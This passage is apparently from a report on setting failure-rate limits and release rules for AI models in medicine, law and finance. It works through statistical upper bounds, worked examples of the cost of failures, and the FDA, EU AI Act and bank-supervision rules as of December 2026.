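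A score of 60% doesn't show how serious the errors in the other 40% of answers are. If one in 100 of those failed answers would seriously mislead an investor, serious failures make up 0.4% of all answers. If one in four would, they make up 10%.

*Fin-RATE* (2026) examined many model outputs on filings and sorted the errors into detailed types. Models trained for finance did well on calculations and terminology but badly on complex reasoning. These findings help engineers decide what to fix, but they don't show how much harm the errors would do.

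Older tests mostly checked whether a model could find and combine numbers. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) describes FinanceBench, which has more than 10,000 questions on filings. GPT-4 Turbo, now outdated, gave mixed results on it. SECQUE, a newer set, has 565 questions written by experts. A model could answer all 565 without a serious error and still make serious errors on 0.5% of such questions.

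None of this shows how often an AI adviser would give a customer ruinous advice. An assistant can read a bond's prospectus correctly and still recommend the bond to a pensioner who needs the money next year. Nubank's tests of its customer-service agents used conversations instead of filings, but they measured satisfaction and needless transfers to staff. A test of advice would have to include each customer's savings, debts and plans, and graders would have to decide what was suitable before knowing how the investment turned out. Otherwise, they might mark reckless advice as good because the market happened to rise.

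### How errors differ between the fields

These differences affect how much a vendor can learn before release and how much it can safely leave until afterwards. The examples in the table are typical rather than exhaustive.

| | Medicine | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program can check | Dose, unit, known drug interaction | Whether a case exists, wording of a quotation | Sums, figures copied from a filing |
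| An expert has to judge | Missed diagnosis, missing warning | Whether a case supports the argument | Whether advice suits the customer |
| Shows soon | Overdose, often within hours | Invented case, when the other side looks it up | Wrong total, when someone reconciles the accounts |
| Shows late | Missed cancer, after months or years | Faulty contract clause, when a dispute begins | Unsuitable pension plan, at retirement |
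| Can be put right | Wrong dose that a pharmacist stops | Bad citation in a draft | Wrong figure in an unpublished report |
| Often can't | Death, organ damage | Missed deadline for a claim | Savings lost in a failed investment |

Finance seems the easiest field for automatic checks, since so much of the work involves numbers with a traceable source. A program can compare thousands of figures with the original filings overnight, which makes a test with 30,000 cases realistic, but it can't check advice this way. In law, too, only some errors can be checked automatically. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes errors that range from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client, and says that checking against court records catches many of them. Lexis+ AI once gave an answer based on *Casey*, an abortion case that the US Supreme Court had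 overruled in 2022. Because the case is real, a program that only checks whether cases exist would have passed the answer, but one that also checks whether they have been overruled could have caught the error. Medicine is harder to check this way, because most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found were omissions.

Complaints after launch are a useful measure only of errors that show quickly. A lawyer who cites an invented case may hear about it within weeks, because the opposing lawyer has every reason to look. Nobody has the same motive to check a contract that both sides are happy with. If a medical assistant tells someone that a changing mole is nothing to worry about, the cancer may be found two years later at another hospital, where no one knows about the conversation. A vendor could sell such a product for years and receive few complaints without knowing how often it fails.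 For such errors, expert grading before release is often the only measurement the vendor gets in time to act.

Mistakes in law look the easiest of the three to reverse because courts can correct their own errors. Charlotin's database includes a case in which a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award based on nonexistent authorities, and another in which Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order. But both reversals happened because somebody noticed the problem. In an Iowa appeal, a person without a lawyer cited two invented cases, and the court treated the issues as waived because no valid authority supported them. Financial losses are reversible in principle, but only if the firm is solvent enough to compensate the customer and the customer can show that the advice was wrong. Medicine has the most errors that cannot be corrected later. An overdose, for example, can harm a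 patient before a reviewer opens the record.

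## Making the release decision

A vendor should define a critical failure and set its failure limits before the test. If the people who want to release the system already know that it failed once in 3,000 cases, they are likely to choose a limit that allows that rate.

### A rule written in advance

A release rule can fit on one page. It identifies the exact release candidate, the population of uses, the number of cases, the graders, the confidence level and the highest acceptable failure rate for each severity level. The limits could be those suggested earlier: one level 3 failure in 1,000 outputs and one level 4 failure in 10,000. The rule should also cover whether crashed trials count, because this choice can decide the result when a test finds only one or two failures.

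The vendor should compare each limit with the upper bound on the failure rate, not with the estimate. A test with no failures gives an estimate of zero whether it has 100 cases or 30,000, but the upper bound is about 3% with 100 cases and 0.01% with 30,000. A vendor that used the estimate could improve its chances of meeting the limit by running a smaller test.

Writing the rule first also shows whether the planned test is large enough. A test of 3,000 cases with no failures can't show that the system meets the level 4 limit, which takes 30,000 cases. The vendor then has to pay for the larger test, defend a looser limit to its customers, or redesign the product so that the failure can't happen.

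*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) criticises a discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for not explaining how makers of generative medical devices should set their acceptance criteria. One way to set a limit is to start from the number of failures a customer would tolerate. If a hospital expects 120,000 answers a year and would accept at most 12 level 3 failures, its limit is one level 3 failure per 10,000 answers.

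The rule should name one person who can overrule the result, preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written for banks, recommends "effective challenge" by experts with enough independence and standing to get things changed. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is finished, the guidance recommends that it tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

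An override of a release rule can follow the same pattern. The record might read "Limit 0.10%, upper bound 0.16%, released to two law firms until 1 March, with a lawyer checking every citation", followed by the reason and a signature. Somebody then has to review the decision by the end date. If the same person has overruled four of the last five results, anyone who reads the records can see that the limits aren't restricting releases.

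### Choosing a standard of comparison

An absolute limit is easy to explain and doesn't get looser when competing products are bad. But the number is partly arbitrary, and a system that misses it may still be safer than the care patients get now, in which case keeping it off the market also causes deaths.

Comparing a new version with the current one is attractive because customers already live with the current version's failures, and the vendor can run both on the same questions. However, the comparison is weak when failures are rare. Suppose the old version fails on four questions and the new one on a single different question. If the two were equally bad, a result at least this favourable to the new version would still occur 19% of the time. To have an 80% chance of showing that the failure rate has halved from 0.1% to 0.05%, the vendor would need about 37,000 separate questions for each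 version. Also, if each version is allowed a failure rate 10% higher than the one before, ten releases can multiply the rate by 2.6, so the vendor should keep one early version as a fixed reference.

Comparing a system with unaided professionals comes closest to measuring whether patients or clients would be better off. The radiologists in the chest X-ray study made critical errors in 1.2% of reports, so a limit of one in 10,000 would require software to make them at 1/120 of that rate. According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA paper considers several bases for comparison, including a panel of qualified clinicians, ordinary clinical practice, and whatever would happen without the device, such as a long wait for a specialist. The choice can decide the result, because a system may perform worse than the panel but still be much better than a long wait.

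The comparison is expensive, because professionals have to answer the same cases under realistic conditions. It can also hide the fact that a model can repeat a mistake about a drug in every hospital that uses it, while a doctor with the same mistaken belief affects that doctor's patients. If professionals will use the product, the fair comparison is between those working with it and those working without it, as in the Nairobi trial.

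For severe failures, the safest basis for a release decision is an absolute limit on the failure rate, and professionals' own failure rate can help set that limit. Comparing the new version with the current one works better as an extra condition, to stop a vendor from replacing a good product with a worse one that still meets the limit.

### One failure in 3,000 cases

Suppose a legal research assistant answers 3,000 questions drawn at random from real use and invents a precedent once. Customers will use it 50,000 times a month. The estimated failure rate is one in 3,000, or about 17 failures a month. Solving the earlier formula for test plans with $n=3{,}000$ and $c=1$ gives a 95% upper bound of 0.158%, or 79 failures a month. The matching lower bound is just under one a month, so the range is very wide. If the limit for level 3 failures is 0.1%, the candidate fails because its upper bound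 is above the limit, even though its estimated rate is only a third of it. A new test that allowed one failure would need about 4,740 cases.

Whether 79 failures a month would be tolerable depends on what each one costs. Suppose each use saves a lawyer five minutes, worth $10, for a total of $500,000 a month.

| Harm per failure | Monthly harm at the estimate | Monthly harm at the upper bound | Compared with the $500,000 benefit |
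|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (a small fine) | $17,000 | $79,000 | Smaller either way |
| $10,000 (a large fine and a new filing) | $167,000 | $790,000 | Depends on the true rate |
| $200,000 (a lost claim) | $3.3 million | $15.8 million | Larger either way |

The harm at which the product stops being worthwhile is $30,000 per failure at the estimated rate and about $6,300 at the upper bound.

The true failure rate is probably lower than the upper bound, so a decision theorist could object to using the bound in this calculation. If all failure rates seemed equally likely before the test, the average rate after it is 2/3,002, or about 33 failures a month. At $10,000 each, they would cost $333,000, and releasing the product would be worthwhile. Using the average is reasonable for losses that the vendor can fully repay, but not for a lost claim, because the lawyers get the saved time and the client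 bears the loss. The vendor should therefore apply the severity limits first and use the money calculation only to choose among the options that meet them.

### A costly failure that the test missed

The table covers only the kind of failure that the test found. Suppose that once in a million uses, the assistant also gives the wrong filing deadline for a class action, and thousands of people lose claims worth $50 million in total. The 3,000 cases had a 99.7% chance of missing this. In use it would happen about once every 20 months, and the expected loss is

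$$50{,}000\times\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\times \$50\text{ million}=\$2.5\text{ million a month}.$$

That is 15 times the expected loss from invented precedents at $10,000 each. Even if the wrong deadline occurred only once in ten million uses, it would cost $250,000 a month, more than all the invented precedents together.

The test alone can't rule out 50 wrong deadlines a month, which would cost $2.5 billion, though nobody would expect that many. The vendor will do better by reducing the possible harm. An ordinary program could calculate the deadlines, or the assistant could refuse to give deadlines for class actions and refer the lawyer to the court's rules.

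### Between releasing and not releasing

The vendor could block the use in which the failure occurred. Suppose the invented precedent came from a question about employment tribunals, which make up 4% of the test. Without those questions, the vendor has 2,880 cases with no failures and an upper bound of 0.104% on the failure rate. This figure is mislading because the vendor chose what to remove after seeing where the failure was, and any vendor with a single failure could do the same. The vendor needs to test new cases from the remaining uses, including some in which users try to get round the block.

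Mandatory review is another option. If lawyers check every answer and catch 80% of the invented precedents, the upper bound falls from 79 a month to about 16. But at three minutes per answer, the checks take 2,500 hours a month, which is 60% of the time the assistant saves. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that American bank examiners distinguish between a person who approves each output before use and one who monitors the system and can step in. Only approval before use helps when a failure causes harm immediately.

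The vendor can also start small, with 1,000 uses a month. The upper bound is then fewer than two failures a month, and experts can grade every answer. At that pace, it would take 30 months to collect the 30,000 clean answers needed for a level 4 limit, so the vendor has to expand in steps, with a written condition for each. The FDA's TEMPO pilot allows something similar for digital health products. MedTech Dive reports that participants can collect real-world data while exempt from the usual authorisation before sale. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent.

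Every release needs a trigger for withdrawal, and the vendor should calculate how well the trigger would work. Suppose customers use the assistant 5,000 times a month, and the vendor will withdraw it if they report ten level 3 failures in a month. If the true failure rate is at the limit of 0.1%, the chance of withdrawal in any one month is 3%. If the rate is three times the limit, the chance is 93%. These figures assume that customers notice and report every failure. If they report only half, the chance of withdrawing a system that fails at three times the limit drops to 22%.

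A single level 4 failure should be enough to pause the product. At a true rate of one in 10,000, which is just within the limit, at least one such failure would occur in 39% of months with 5,000 uses. The vendor should therefore use the pause to investigate, rather than treat the failure as proof that the product is too dangerous. Customers also need to practise working without the product, since a hospital that has closed its pharmacists' phone line can't easily switch the assistant off.

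### Checking the forecast after release

The most useful check is to grade a random sample of real outputs with the same definitions and graders as before. Suppose experts grade 6,000 outputs after release and find six critical failures. The estimated rate has tripled, from one in 3,000 to one in 1,000. If the true rate hadn't changed, each of the seven failures in the two samples would have had a two-thirds chance of falling in the larger one, and six or more would have done so 26% of the time. The vendor therefore can't conclude that the product got worse. It also can't conclude that the product meets the 0.1% limit, because the upper bound from the new sample is about 0.2%. If a larger sample confirmed the difference, the vendor could replay recent conversations in the test environment to help determine whether the questions had changed or the test had been unrealistic.

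The FDA paper discusses sampling of this kind by independent clinicians, along with repeated benchmark tests and monitoring for gradual decline in performance. The Federal Reserve recommends comparing a model's outputs with what later happened, which for a credit model means checking who repaid their loans. A legal vendor could follow a sample of court filings through to judgment, which would reveal some errors that experts missed when they read the answers.

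### Which changes need a new test

A new model, a new tool that can act on records, or a new group of users calls for a full release evaluation. An assistant that was safe for nurses may be dangerous for parents, who won't recognise an absurd dose. The Federal Reserve similarly advises additional analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original use. If the vendor corrects only one page of the drug reference, it can test the questions that depend on that page and a smaller random sample of the rest. Even a small change to the system prompt can affect every answer, so it normally needs the full evaluation too.

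Medical device manufacturers can agree on some changes with the FDA in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the planned changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they carry. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new marketing application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Such a plan suits a yearly update to a dosing table much better than a switch to a new language model, because nobody can describe the new model's faults beforehand.

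The company that supplies the underlying model sometimes changes it without telling the vendor. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultant who helps firms get FDA clearance, recommends rerunning a test every night to detect such changes. A nightly run of 200 questions could show that many answers had changed, but that is too few questions to show whether a failure rate of one in 3,000 had tripled, so the vendor should run a full test after any unexplained change. The vendor should also negotiate a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of any update.

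### What the rules ask for in December 2026

None of the main American and European rules for these products sets a numerical failure rate. The vendor or its customer chooses the rate, and a regulator sometimes checks the reasons.

**Medical devices.** The FDA regulates software as a device when the software has a medical purpose covered by the law, and some AI features need no review before sale. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 FDA discussion paper, is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for evidence. It ranks risk by how independently the software acts and how badly a wrong output could hurt someone. Evaluation would cover the finished device rather than the language model alone, first with benchmark tests and then under clinical conditions. The FDA has not settled what sample size a vendor would need and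 asks the public how to choose one. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments on the paper.

The most disputed idea in it is to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" (quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026) in return for more monitoring after sale. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that monitoring finds failures no earlier study could predict and costs companies less. That argument is good when failures are frequent and mild, but when a failure is rare and fatal, the first evidence from monitoring may be a death. Lenz notes that the FDA's device centre has suggested such a trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

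**The EU AI Act** comes closest to requiring a numerical standard. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the systems' purpose, but providers choose the thresholds. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which providers must declare in the instructions.

These duties don't apply yet. Cooley reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. Secure Privacy lists credit scoring in the first group and medical devices in the second. A research tool for law firms will usually fall outside both groups, because the Act's list covers AI that helps courts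 interpret and apply the law, not AI that helps lawyers.

**Banks.** The Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies replaced their guidance on model risk in April 2026. The new guidance refers to a bank's own performance thresholds. It excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing, but says a bank's ordinary risk management should still guide the controls on them. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, adds that examiners won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance.

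The OCC partly filled the gap in November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that does address generative AI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The framework suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, and that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. Morrison Foerster points out that it creates no enforceable standards. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, also have a set of examination questions and risk tiers, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

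Professional duties fall on the lawyer who uses an AI tool, not on its vendor. Under Rule 11 of the US federal civil procedure rules, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, advises that how much checking a lawyer owes depends on the tool and the task. In one example, a lawyer who has found a tool's summaries accurate on a smaller set of contracts may not need to read every contract in a large collection. The opinion doesn't specify how many contracts to check. If the lawyer checks 50 and finds no serious errors, the tool could still be getting nearly 6% of the contracts in the collection seriously wrong.
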